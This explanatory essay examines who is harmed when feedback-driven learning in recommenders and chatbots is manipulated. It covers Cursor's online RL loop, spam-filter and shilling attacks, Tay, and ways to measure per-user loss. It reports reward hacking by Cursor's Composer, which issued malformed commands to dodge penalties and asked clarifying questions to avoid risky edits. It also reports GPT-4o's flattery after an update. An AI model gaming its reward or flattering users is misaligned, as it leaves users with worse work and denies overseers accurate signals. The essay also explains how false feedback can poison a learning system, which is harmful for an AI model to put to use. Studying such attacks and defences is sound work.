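# Who bears the harm when continual learning from users is manipulated

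## How input from a few users changes a system for everyone

Continual learning from users means repeatedly updating a deployed system using their clicks, ratings, text or feedback. Video sites reorder their suggestions as viewing habits change, mail services adjust their spam filters when people press "report spam", and companies retrain their chatbots on the answers that people liked. In ordinary training, a company trains a system on a fixed set of data and releases it, and the system then stays the same until the next release.

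Most people who send signals are benign users, who use a system for its ordinary purpose and respond sincerely, however unusual their tastes. A manipulator is a person or group that sends false signals to change what others receive. Both use the same controls, and the system learns from all their signals together, so a false signal can change the service for people who have never dealt with the manipulator.

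A recommender is software that picks items a person may like from a catalogue too large to browse. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's rating of an item from other people's ratings. If viewers who agreed with Ana about twenty films also liked a twenty-first, the recommender suggests it to Ana. The calculation needs no information about the films themselves, so good suggestions depend on sincere ratings. Chatbots more often learn from preference feedback, in which people show which answers they like better by giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers. Developers convert this feedback into a reward, a number for each answer, and adjust the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This training is called reinforcement learning (RL).

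### One turn of the learning cycle

Cursor, a program that software developers use to write code with AI models, is a current example. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). At the end of November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product is now called Grok Build. Cursor published its accounts of learning from users before the name change.

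The simpler of Cursor's two learning systems is Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of its training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If developers accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training to raise the average reward therefore favours suggestions that developers accept more than a quarter of the time and suppresses the rest. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

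The same arithmetic shows roughly what false signals can do. Take a kind of suggestion that honest developers accept 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.05, so training suppresses it. Now suppose that a share c of the signals about that kind of suggestion, called the contamination rate, comes from manipulators whose accounts always accept. The acceptance rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8c, which passes the 25% mark once c exceeds 6.25%. Developers who work in that context then start seeing a suggestion that four out of five of them do not want. This threshold is only an illustration, because Cursor's real reward is more complicated and a neural network does not learn each kind of suggestion separately. But since c is a share of the signals about one kind of suggestion, a handful of accounts might be enough to pass the threshold in a rarely used programming language, however large the total traffic.

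The damage lasts longer when manipulation suppresses a good suggestion than when it promotes a bad one. Honest developers keep rejecting an unwanted suggestion whenever it appears, so once the false acceptances stop, those rejections should remove it within a few updates. But when false rejections have suppressed a good suggestion, few developers see it and can accept it, so it recovers only to the extent that it is still sampled at random during training.

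Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, runs commands and edits files over many steps. (In July 2026 Composer 2.5 remained on offer beside the newer Grok 4.5, according to Cursor.) Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, describe the whole cycle:

1. Developers work with the current version and respond to what it does.
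2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these exchanges and distils them into reward signals.
3. Its training system calculates from the pooled signals how to adjust all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including one called CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users, and their responses to it start the next round.

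One cycle takes about five hours, so a new version can ship several times a day. The result is a pooled update, a change learned from many users' signals and applied to all of them. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. Large batches also dilute each person's contribution.

The Cursor team's safeguards are tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The team worries about the model gaming its reward. They used to discard training examples in which Composer had issued a malformed command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team then began counting those commands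 as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after monitoring showed a steep fall in editing.

Jackson and colleagues on the Cursor team argue that learning from live use makes such tricks easier to catch, because "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a benchmark. That holds for benign users but gives no protection against accounts whose owners want the reward to be wrong, which the team does not discuss. Elie Bursztein, the leader of Google's anti-abuse research team, assumed that some users would be hostile. His *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) advised developers to make sure that no small group of users or internet addresses can supply a large fraction of the training data.

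Smaller teams are building the same loop. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that stores live exchanges, trains on them in the background and loads the updated model into the running service. An exchange can stay in the store for up to 25 or 50 updates, depending on the training method, so a single bad example may change the weights several times.

### Where the learning is kept

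Who a false signal can affect depends on where the system stores what it has learned. Composer stores it in shared weights, so a change there can reach everyone who uses that version, including people whose requests are unrelated to those that produced the signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure of how far ordinary feedback spreads. Its method treats a person's next message as a comment on the previous answer. The model computes how probable each token of its answer was, then computes it again with the next message in view. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so tokens that look less probable in hindsight become rarer. For example, if someone asks for a yes or no, gets a sentence and complains, the extra words become less probable.

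In one study, researchers trained several small open models on about 14,000 logged conversations and tested them on standard benchmarks. The score of one model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the mathematics and coding questions of another test. Feedback from one group of people thus improved some answers for other people and made some slightly worse, although nobody intended harm. False feedback would affect other people through the same training process.

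Other systems store what they learn in shared memory or rating tables. A collaborative-filtering recommender can look up stored ratings each time it makes a prediction, and an agent (a chatbot that also carries out tasks) can consult notes from earlier jobs. A false entry then affects the people whose requests draw on it, such as viewers whose tastes resemble those of a fake account or users who ask about the subject of a false note. An operator who finds the entry can delete it so that later answers don't use it.

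Once a model has been trained on its notes, deleting a bad one leaves the trained behaviour in place. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft Research that does this kind of training on purpose. The model first writes down general lessons from a batch of 15 to 50 sessions. It is then trained to behave without the lessons as it would with them in its prompt, and the improved model goes back into use and gathers more. Dong and colleagues tested the method on two text-based puzzle games, which are quite different from conversations with the public.

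Per-user state, such as a chatbot's memory of one person's past conversations, normally changes only what that person receives. Users who give false information to their own accounts harm nobody else, so a manipulator would need a way into another person's account. This separation ends if the company trains a shared model on those private histories. Cursor's researchers are exploring versions of Composer tailored to single organisations. A false signal would then affect only the sender's colleagues, but there would be fewer honest signals to outweigh it.

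### Honest users who mislead the system

Sincere feedback, pooled across users, can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

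OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the update. Offline tests looked good, and the small group who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked it. The rollout finished on 25 April. By the 27th the company had responded to the problem by changing the model's standing instructions, and on the 28th it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. For several days, people who had never pressed a feedback button got worse advice because of those who had. Looking for suspicious accounts would not have helped, because the signals OpenAI described were ordinary approval from ordinary users. The company also noticed that a user's stored memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

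Easily pleased users can mislead a system with sincere feedback, as when a developer accepts code without noticing the bug in it. Non-mainstream users report their own tastes sincerely and correctly, but their ratings often disagree with the majority's, so they may look much like manipulators. Manipulators differ from both groups in intent, which clicks don't record. Any defence that relies only on patterns in the feedback will therefore sometimes exclude feedback from honest users.

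A user can be hostile without manipulating what a system learns. Fallah and colleagues had a second model play a user who tried to talk the first into breaking its rules. Under this pressure, the first model followed the rules 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% of the time after training with the best of their methods. The hostile messages were useful for training because an automatic checker, which the attacker could not influence, determined what counted as success. If the attacker had also supplied the ratings, the same process could have taught the model to break its rules.

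### What manipulators want

The most common commercial motive is to promote something or demote a rival. Spammers, for example, want their mail to reach inboxes, and Gmail's filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. Bursztein reported that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. If the attempts had succeeded, more junk and fraud would have reached people who had no part in the reporting. Bursztein does not say whether any did, so they are evidence of intent and scale but not of damage.

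Attackers also use the same methods to demote legitimate content. In 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also describes attackers who gave innocent people's content large amounts of fake approval, hoping to trigger Google's defences against cheating and get the owners punished.

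A manipulator may instead want to make a chatbot give a false answer about a product, a person or a medicine. This harms the people who ask about that subject and believe the answer. Other users may notice nothing, and a model that is wrong on a single point could easily pass a broad quality test like those Cursor runs before each release.

General sabotage aims to make the system bad for everybody. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless by causing it to mark ordinary mail as spam. They also built a focused attack, a form of demotion, that corrupted the training data to keep particular messages from one chosen victim.

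Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of public sabotage. The company released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 for people aged 18 to 24, and it was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people"; Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published an apology. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and that this produced some of the most hateful tweets. Tay posted those tweets without having learned anything, so they don't support the common use of the episode as proof that a chatbot can learn bad behaviour from users.

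## Choosing a baseline and measuring each user's loss

The harm that manipulation does to a person is the difference between the service they received and the service they would have received without it. Nobody sees the unmanipulated service, so an assessor has to build a copy of it, called the counterfactual baseline, using the same software, training settings and honest signals but leaving out the manipulators' signals. The assessor then scores both copies on benign users only, because manipulators' accounts approve of whatever they promote and would make the manipulated copy look better than it is. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018) made this comparison in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, using real reviews from Yelp and Amazon. They trained a recommender with and without the suspected spammers' ratings and measured its prediction errors for everyone else.

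The version that was running before the manipulation is a poor substitute for this baseline, because a system that learns continually also changes in response to honest feedback. Suppose that over a week honest feedback improves people's recommendations by 0.10 rating points, while false signals worsen them by 0.04 points. A before-and-after comparison would show only the net gain of 0.06. The A/B tests that Jackson and colleagues ran at Cursor similarly can't show how much better an update would have been without false signals.

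Deleting the false signals afterwards does not fully restore the honest record. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people moved their ratings towards the predictions they saw, even when the experimenters had altered those predictions. Sincere users who see an inflated prediction may therefore give inflated ratings, which train the next version. In a simulation, researchers can avoid this problem by running two histories from the start, one with manipulators and one without. A live service could keep a small random group of users on a version that learns only from accounts the service has checked, though this group would miss some improvements.

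Two training runs of the same system also differ by chance. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, deleted one randomly chosen record from datasets of 134,000 to 1.3 million records and retrained four recommenders, holding all other randomness fixed. Every user's ranked list changed. On a scale where 1 means identical lists and about 0.5 means randomly shuffled lists, the average similarity was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, but standard accuracy scores changed by less than 0.004.

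A changed list is therefore weak evidence of harm. An assessor needs a noise floor, which is how much a user's score varies when nobody has manipulated anything. The assessor can estimate it by training the baseline several times, with different random seeds and a few honest records missing. Without a noise floor, about half of all users could look worse off after a harmless update, because chance raises some scores and lowers others.

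### When the manipulators are unknown

Researchers who add false signals to a dataset can exclude exactly those signals from the baseline, but the operator of a live service can exclude only signals from accounts it has caught. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers find only part of the manipulated data. They tampered with the training images of several image classifiers, for example by swapping the labels of some cats and dogs, then deleted between 10% and 100% of the tampered images and retrained the models. Even when they deleted 80% of the tampered images, retraining did not undo the damage from manipulating just 1% of the training data.

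An assessor who used such a model as the baseline would be comparing one damaged system with another. If a group of users loses 0.50 rating points under the manipulated system and 0.35 under the imperfect baseline, the measured loss is only 0.15. Recommenders differ from image classifiers, so the 80% figure may not apply to them. But in any system, missed manipulators will generally make the harm look too small.

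Wrongly accused users can make the harm look too small as well. Shrestha and colleagues counted an Amazon reviewer as a spammer after a single favourable review that most voters had found unhelpful, and they removed everything that person had written. For beauty products, the prediction error for the remaining users then rose from 0.871 to 0.901. Some of the deleted reviewers were probably sincere customers whose ratings had been useful. In such cases:

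measured loss = loss from the manipulation − value of the honest data removed

If the manipulation makes the system 0.03 points worse for users, but missing honest data makes the baseline 0.05 points worse, the measured loss is −0.02 and the manipulation seems to have helped. An assessor can estimate the value of the missing data by deleting the same number of ratings from accounts that nobody suspects and measuring how much worse the system becomes. This correction is only rough because wrongly accused users may differ from the average user. For instance, the ratings of users with non-mainstream tastes matter most to the few people who share those tastes.

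Building two baselines also helps, one that excludes only the accounts that are certainly false and one that excludes every suspect account. If the results differ widely, the labels are too poor to support a single figure. If the results agree, both may still be too low, because leaving in false accounts and removing genuine ones both usually lower the estimate.

### From changed scores to losses

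Let Q(u) be the quality of what benign user u receives. For a recommender, it might be the average rating that the user would give to the ten items at the top of the list. For a chatbot, it might be the share of the user's questions that it answers correctly. The per-user loss is then:

loss(u) = Q(u) in the baseline − Q(u) in the manipulated system

A negative loss means that the user gained. Averaging the losses separately for the people inside and outside the manipulator's target gives two further measures:

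target damage = total loss of the targeted users ÷ number of targeted users

collateral damage = total loss of the other benign users ÷ number of those users

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) use the same division for classifiers and measure quality by accuracy. In their experiments on attacked subgroups, the manipulator keeps collateral damage low to avoid notice. In general sabotage everyone is a target, so there is no collateral damage to measure. When the target is a topic, the same person's questions about it count towards target damage and their other questions towards collateral damage. The assessor also needs to know the target to make this division. Goel and colleagues note that a manipulator may try to hide it, in which case the assessor has to look for it in the losses.

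Research on recommenders more often reports prediction shift and hit ratio, because neither requires knowing what anyone really likes. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, define them as follows, where p is the predicted rating without the manipulation and p′ the predicted rating with it:

shift for user u and item i = p′(u, i) − p(u, i)

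prediction shift = average of these shifts over all tested users and items

hit ratio of item i = users who have i among their top N recommendations ÷ users tested

(Some researchers also use "hit rate" for a measure of accuracy, the share of cases in which the list contains the item that the user went on to choose. A manipulator wants to raise the promoted item's hit ratio, while an operator wants to raise accuracy.)

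Neither measure shows whether the user is worse off. In an example from Mobasher and colleagues, a recommender predicts that a reader named Alice would give a book a rating of 2. Fake profiles raise the prediction to 5, and the book enters her recommendations. If the original prediction was right, she may waste her money. But the same shift and hit would benefit a reader who would love the book.

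A changed score may also never affect what a user sees. In the logs of the film site MovieLens, Lam and Riedl found that half of all browsing sessions in the recommendations ended within the first 40 films. A film whose predicted rating rises from 2 to 3 will seldom enter that range, while one that rises from 4 to 4.5 might. In one of their tests, 100 crude fake profiles raised the predictions for the promoted films by only 0.069 points on average, but the films appeared in people's top 40 more than three times as often. With 100 better-informed profiles, the predictions rose by 0.471 points, but the films appeared only about twice as often. Lam and Riedl also saw in small trials that promoting a film to one user sometimes lowered its prediction for others, so an average shift near zero can result from large rises and falls that cancel out.

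Steady average quality does not prove safety either. In *VENOMREC* (2026), a promoted item went from never appearing in the top five to an exposure rate of about 3%, while the average quality of recommendations barely changed. Only 0.05% of users were fake. In *AlignPoison* (2026), manipulation left average accuracy for benign users slightly lower in some cases and slightly higher in others.

### Bad items, displaced items and a worse service

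A recommendation list has a limited number of places, so a promoted item pushes another out. If a user would have rated the promoted item 2 and the displaced item 4.5, the loss for that place is 2.5 points. This user is shown something bad and also misses something good. A user can also miss something better without being shown anything bad. For example, a promoted film the user would rate 4 may displace one they would rate 5, and they enjoy the film without knowing they missed a better one.

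When a manipulator demotes an item, each user's loss depends on what the system recommends instead. Suppose false ratings hide a restaurant that two diners would each rate 4.8. The diner with common tastes is sent to another restaurant they would rate 4.6, and loses 0.2 points. The diner with unusual tastes may be sent to one they would rate only 3.0, a loss of 1.8. The prediction shift for the hidden restaurant is the same for both diners, but the one with few substitutes bears most of the harm.

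These losses also differ in how easily an operator can notice them. Someone who buys a bad product can return it, complain or leave a low rating. Someone who misses a good product doesn't know it, so an operator who counts complaints will overlook that loss. To find the missing items, the operator has to compare each user's list with the list from the baseline.

Manipulation, especially general sabotage, can also make the whole service worse by causing errors unrelated to any particular item. One way to isolate this loss is to remove the promoted or demoted item from both lists, fill its place with the next item, and compare the lists again. Any remaining loss comes from changes elsewhere in the service. When such losses are spread evenly across users, the average describes them well.

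Rating points are a reasonable unit of loss for film recommendations. But a fraudulent shop costs its customers money, and a false answer about a medicine can harm someone's health, so an assessor of systems that direct people to shops or answer medical questions should record those harms directly.

### Summaries that show who loses

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, argue that an average treats users as interchangeable. They illustrate this with two pairs of search engines. In one pair, the average quality of the results differed by 0.003, which was statistically significant, though the difference on any single query was at most about 0.04. In the other pair, the average difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant, but the difference on some queries was as much as 0.6. A test of the average would have flagged only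 the pair whose differences few people could notice. Ekstrand and colleagues recommend plotting the change for every user and reporting medians and deciles beside the mean.

The same problem arises with losses from manipulation. Suppose that a system has 10,000 benign users, of whom 9,000 lose nothing, 800 lose 0.05 rating points and 200 lose 1.0. The total loss is 800 × 0.05 + 200 × 1.0 = 240 points, and the average is 0.024, which nobody would notice on a five-point scale. But the 200 badly affected users lose 200 of the 240 points, so 2% of users bear 83% of the total. Four summaries give a fuller account than the average:

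| Summary | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users worse off | Users whose loss exceeds the noise floor ÷ all benign users | 10%, if the noise floor is below 0.05 |
| Average loss among them | Their total loss ÷ their number | 0.24 |
| Loss of the worst-off tenth | Average loss of the 10% of users who lose most | 0.24 |
| Gap between groups | Average loss in one group − average loss among everyone else | 0.40, if the 200 belong to a group of 500 whose other members lose nothing |

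The second and third results agree only because exactly a tenth of the users lose something. If all 10,000 users had lost 0.024 points each, the average across all users would be the same, but the share worse off would be 100% and the worst-off tenth would lose only 0.024 each. If scores vary by 0.06 from one training run to the next, the losses of the 800 could be due to chance. Excluding them lowers the share worse off to 2% and raises the average loss among those still counted to 1.0.

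Gains should be reported separately from losses, because the two can cancel out in an average. If the promoted film suited 240 of the unaffected users and each of them gained a full point, the average loss would be zero, even though the 200 people who lost a point would be no better off.

The loss of the worst-off tenth is an example of conditional value at risk, the average loss in the tail of a distribution. In *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023), Togashi, Oka and colleagues train a recommender to reduce this quantity for the users whose recommendations are poorest. An assessor measuring harm from manipulation should instead rank people by how much they lost compared with the baseline, which can pick out different people. When Ekstrand and colleagues tested three recommenders, at least a tenth of users scored about zero with each one, because the recommendations near the top of their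 lists contained almost nothing they had chosen. A score of zero can't fall, so it can't show whether manipulation has harmed the people the system already serves worst. The assessor needs another measure for them, such as whether the new recommendations are fraudulent.

The gap an assessor finds depends on how they divide users into groups. Mobasher and colleagues aimed a promotion at people who liked horror films and found a much higher hit ratio among them than among users as a whole. An assessor who had compared only men with women, or new users with old ones, might have found no gap.

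The gap can also be expressed as a ratio, but a ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, divided the hit ratio among very active users by the hit ratio among less active ones. In one test of four algorithms, the results averaged 2.4, but dividing the average hit ratio for very active users (0.440) by the average for less active users (0.288) gives only 1.5. Most of the discrepancy came from one algorithm, whose result was 5.2 because its hit ratio among less active users was just 0.067. Reporting both groups' figures beside the ratio avoids the problem.

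### Adding up the harm until repair

A loss recurs each time a person meets the changed output, so the total depends on exposure and time:

total harm = sum, over all benign users and all versions until repair, of loss per exposure × number of exposures

At Cursor's fastest pace, a new version every five hours, a manipulation that goes undiscovered for three days has been present for 72 ÷ 5, or about 14, updates. If the loss grows in equal steps to its full size at the fourteenth update, and people use every version equally, the total harm is 7.5 times that of one version at full strength. An assessor who tested only the last version and multiplied by 14 would get nearly double the true figure. An assessor with saved copies of every version could measure the loss at each step.

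Exposure can also change who bears most of the harm. If the losses in the example above are per list viewed, and each of the 1,000 affected users views six lists before the repair, the total is 1,440 points and the 200 badly affected users still bear 83% of it. But if those 200 view only one list each, while the 800 with small losses view 15 each, the 200 lose 200 points and the 800 lose 600, so the people with small losses bear three-quarters of the harm. It is debatable whether 15 barely noticeable losses should count for almost as much as one serious loss, so an assessor should report the loss per exposure and the number of exposures as well as their product.

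*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) estimated how many such exposures occurred when people viewed damaged Wikipedia articles. It counted a version as damaged if editors had later undone it with a comment about vandalism or with anti-vandalism software, then combined the dates of those versions with estimates of each article's traffic. Of 51 billion views between September 2002 and October 2006, about 188 million, or 0.37%, were of damaged articles. The share was 0.67% in the last month. When three people checked a sample by hand, 77% of the flagged versions were damaged, and the method had found 62% of all the damaged ones. The figures are therefore approximate, and the true total may be higher.

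The damage was very unevenly distributed. The 42% of the 2.1 million incidents that editors repaired within about one view did almost no harm. Only 0.75% of incidents lasted for more than 1,000 views, but counts from Priedhorsky and colleagues imply that these produced at least 14% of all damaged views. The worst was the deletion of the whole article "Message" in early 2006, which lasted 35 hours and was viewed 120,000 times. The article was the top Google result for its title, but people edited it only about once every 19 days. Across Wikipedia, the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edited it. Similarly, in a system that learns from its users, an output that many people see may go uncorrected for a long time if few of them give feedback.

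Readers can see a lot of vandalism even when editors fix it quickly. In October 2006, vandals attacked the Wikipedia article "Wiki" so often that 330,000 of its 3.1 million views showed a damaged version. Editors fixed most of the vandalism within minutes or hours, so the average repair time would have made the article look well protected.

A count of damaged views measures exposure but not the loss from each view, because it treats all damage alike. In a sample of 308 incidents, the judges found nonsense in 53%, offensive material in 28% and false information in 20%. A reader can usually recognise a string of random letters and look elsewhere, but someone who believes a wrong date may repeat it. The loss per view is therefore probably much greater for false information than for nonsense, and the harm can continue after an editor has repaired the page.

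## Tracing how fake profiles alter other people's recommendations

In a shilling attack, a manipulator steers a recommender with fake profiles, accounts with made-up ratings or actions. Which genuine users get different recommendations depends on how the recommender uses one person's ratings to predict another's. The two classic methods, nearest neighbours and matrix factorisation, do this differently.

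### Nearest neighbours

A user-based nearest-neighbour recommender predicts Ana's rating of a film in three steps. It compares her past ratings with everyone else's and gives each person a similarity score. From the people who have rated the film, it picks those most similar to her, known as her neighbours. Then it averages their ratings, often giving more weight to the closest matches:

predicted rating = sum of (similarity × neighbour's rating) ÷ sum of similarities

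A fake profile affects this prediction only if it becomes one of Ana's neighbours. Suppose she has ten equally similar neighbours who each gave the film 2 stars, so the prediction is 2.0. If fake profiles giving 5 stars replace three of them, the prediction becomes (7 × 2 + 3 × 5) ÷ 10 = 2.9. Ben, who has no fake neighbours, still gets 2.0. Ana's prediction rises further if the fake profiles resemble her more closely than her genuine neighbours do. If each fake profile has a similarity of 0.9 and each genuine neighbour 0.6, the prediction is about 3.2.

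Some recommenders average the ratings of everyone above a certain similarity instead of a fixed ten people. Adding three fake profiles then raises the prediction from 2.0 to 2.3 for someone with 30 genuine neighbours, but to 3.5 for someone with only three. People with unusual tastes tend to have few genuine neighbours, so a few fake profiles can sway their predictions. But these people may also escape a promotion aimed at the majority, because fake profiles that imitate common tastes don't resemble them.

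Ben may eventually be affected too if the system keeps learning. If the inflated prediction leads Ana to rate the film generously, and she is one of Ben's neighbours, a later update passes part of the change on to his prediction.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes item-based recommenders, which suggest items similar to those a person already likes. If the same people tend to like two books, the recommender treats the books as similar and suggests one to readers of the other. Fake profiles can make two books falsely appear similar. This changes the recommendations for people who liked one of the books, even if their other ratings look nothing like those of the fake profiles.

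### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's numbers by the item's numbers, position by position, and adds the results. Training finds the values that best reproduce the known ratings. Nobody decides what each number, or factor, stands for, although one may track something recognisable, such as a taste for violent films.

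Training usually alternates between two steps. One step holds the item vectors fixed and fits each user's vector to the ratings that user gave. Fake profiles can't change Ana's vector here, because it depends only on her own ratings and the vectors of the items she rated. The other step holds the user vectors fixed and fits each item's vector to all the ratings the item received, including the fake ones. Everybody's prediction for that item uses the new vector, so a change can reach people who have nothing in common with the fake profiles:

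shift for a user = user's vector × change in the item's vector

Here "×" means the same multiplying and adding as before. In the following invented example, fake ratings raise the first number in a film's vector from 0.5 to 1.3:

| User | User's vector | Prediction before, film (0.5, 1) | Prediction after, film (1.3, 1) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 3.6 | +1.6 |
| Ben | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 3.3 | +0.8 |
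| Cleo | (−0.5, 2) | 1.75 | 1.35 | −0.4 |

Ben shares some of Ana's taste for whatever the first factor measures, so the promotion also raises his prediction. Cleo has the opposite taste, so her prediction falls.

### Attacks on one cluster of users

Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, measured how fake profiles alter other people's recommendations. They generated artificial users from real film and book ratings and grouped them by taste into four clusters, usually of 250 users each. They then used fake profiles to promote a poorly rated item to one cluster.

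The result depended mainly on how many genuine ratings the item had from the targeted cluster. In the simplest case, all the genuine ratings come from that cluster and its members share one vector. If we also ignore the small penalty that training places on large numbers, the formula that Shams and Leith derive reduces to:

share of the distance to five stars covered = fake ratings ÷ (fake ratings + genuine ratings)

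With 100 fake ratings and 5 genuine ones, the predicted rating should move 95% of the way to five stars. With the same 100 fake ratings and 250 genuine ones, it should move 29% of the way. Shams and Leith measured shifts of about 90% and 30% at the same proportions on one set of film ratings.

They also report the clusters' vectors and the average change in the promoted item's vector. Multiplying them gives the approximate shift, in rating points, that 100 fake ratings caused in each cluster of film viewers:

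| Genuine ratings of the promoted item | Shift in the targeted cluster | Shift in the other three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5, all from the targeted cluster | +2.2 | +1.4 to +1.5 |
| 250, all from the targeted cluster | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 5 from each of the other clusters | +2.7 | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| 250 from each of the other clusters | +2.5 | about 0 |

In the first case, people outside the target received about two-thirds of the shift, so the collateral damage could be large. In the last case, 750 genuine ratings protected the clusters that gave them but gave the targeted cluster almost no protection. Those ratings hold the item's vector in place only in the directions that matter to the people who gave them, so training can still move it in a direction that matters to someone else. An item with hundreds of genuine ratings can therefore be easy to promote to a group that has rarely rated it.

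Shams and Leith also checked whether the item's predicted rating in the targeted cluster reached 4, which would make a recommendation likely. It did in every test where the genuine ratings came only from the other clusters. When they came from the targeted cluster, the prediction reached 4 with up to 100 genuine ratings but not with 175 or more.

Size alone did not protect a cluster. Shams and Leith enlarged the targeted cluster from 250 to 1,000 users while keeping the number of genuine ratings of the item at five, and the fake profiles had almost the same effect. In a real service, a larger group would probably rate the item more often, and those extra ratings would protect it.

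Cluster size did matter in a separate test that updated only the user vectors. The system in this study gives everyone in a cluster the same predictions, based on the cluster's average vector. Fake profiles that join the cluster shift this average towards their own vectors, more so when it has fewer genuine members. Predictions for other items also changed, roughly in proportion to how closely each item's vector correlated with the promoted item's. But even with two fake profiles for every genuine member, the promoted item's predicted rating moved less than 30% of the way to five stars.

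These tests updated one set of vectors at a time. Shams and Leith then ran ordinary training, which updates both sets repeatedly. The promotion again spread to other clusters and weakened as the targeted cluster supplied more genuine ratings. They found the same pattern in two neural-network recommenders. Because their artificial users are tidier than real ones, the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

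### An attack on one person

Even an attack on a single user can affect many others. Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, added 64 fake profiles to a set of film ratings. The profiles were meant to lower the predicted score of *The Joy Luck Club* for one person, the user whom the recommender expected to like it most. Other people's scores for the film moved too:

| Users who had not rated the film | Average change in predicted score |
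|---|---|
| All of them | −0.48 |
| The 5 predicted to like it most | −8 |
| The 5 predicted to like it least | about +6 |

These are raw scores from the model, which can fall outside the five-star scale, so a fall of 8 doesn't mean eight stars. The people most likely to enjoy the film became less likely to see it, while its score rose for those expected to dislike it. This split isn't visible in the average, which suggests only a mild demotion. The targeted person's other recommendations also got worse. Scores fell by more than 60 on average for the unseen films the model had ranked highest for this person, and rose by about 70 for those it had ranked lowest. Swings this large suggest the model had become unstable for that user, and a model with stronger safeguards against extreme values might react much less.

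Among the users most like the targeted person, similarity to that person accounted for 74% of the variation in how far scores moved (r² = 0.74). Across all users the relationship was weak, so users who differ greatly from the target are not necessarily safe. Christakopoulou and Banerjee also found no clear relationship between an item's similarity to the film and the change in its score.

Lowering a film's score for everybody was harder. In 29 attempts, the average score fell by a full point for only six films and did not fall at all for another six. Users' scores moved in different directions, and the largest changes mostly determined the average. Christakopoulou and Banerjee also assumed a manipulator who knew how the recommender worked and could test fake profiles on a copy of it. Someone without that knowledge would probably achieve less.

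### Newer recommenders

In recent experiments, shared tastes and links between items also influenced who was affected. Mao and colleagues used ten fake profiles to promote books in Amazon data, equal to 0.1% of the users in the data they used to prepare the attack. They compared the effect on a targeted group with similar reading histories to the effect on a random third of all users. In a matrix factorisation model, the promoted book entered the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the similar readers and 0.40% of the random ones. The figures were 0.76% and 0.28% in one neural network, and 0.76% and 0.50% in another. Without manipulation, almost nobody in either group would have seen the book.

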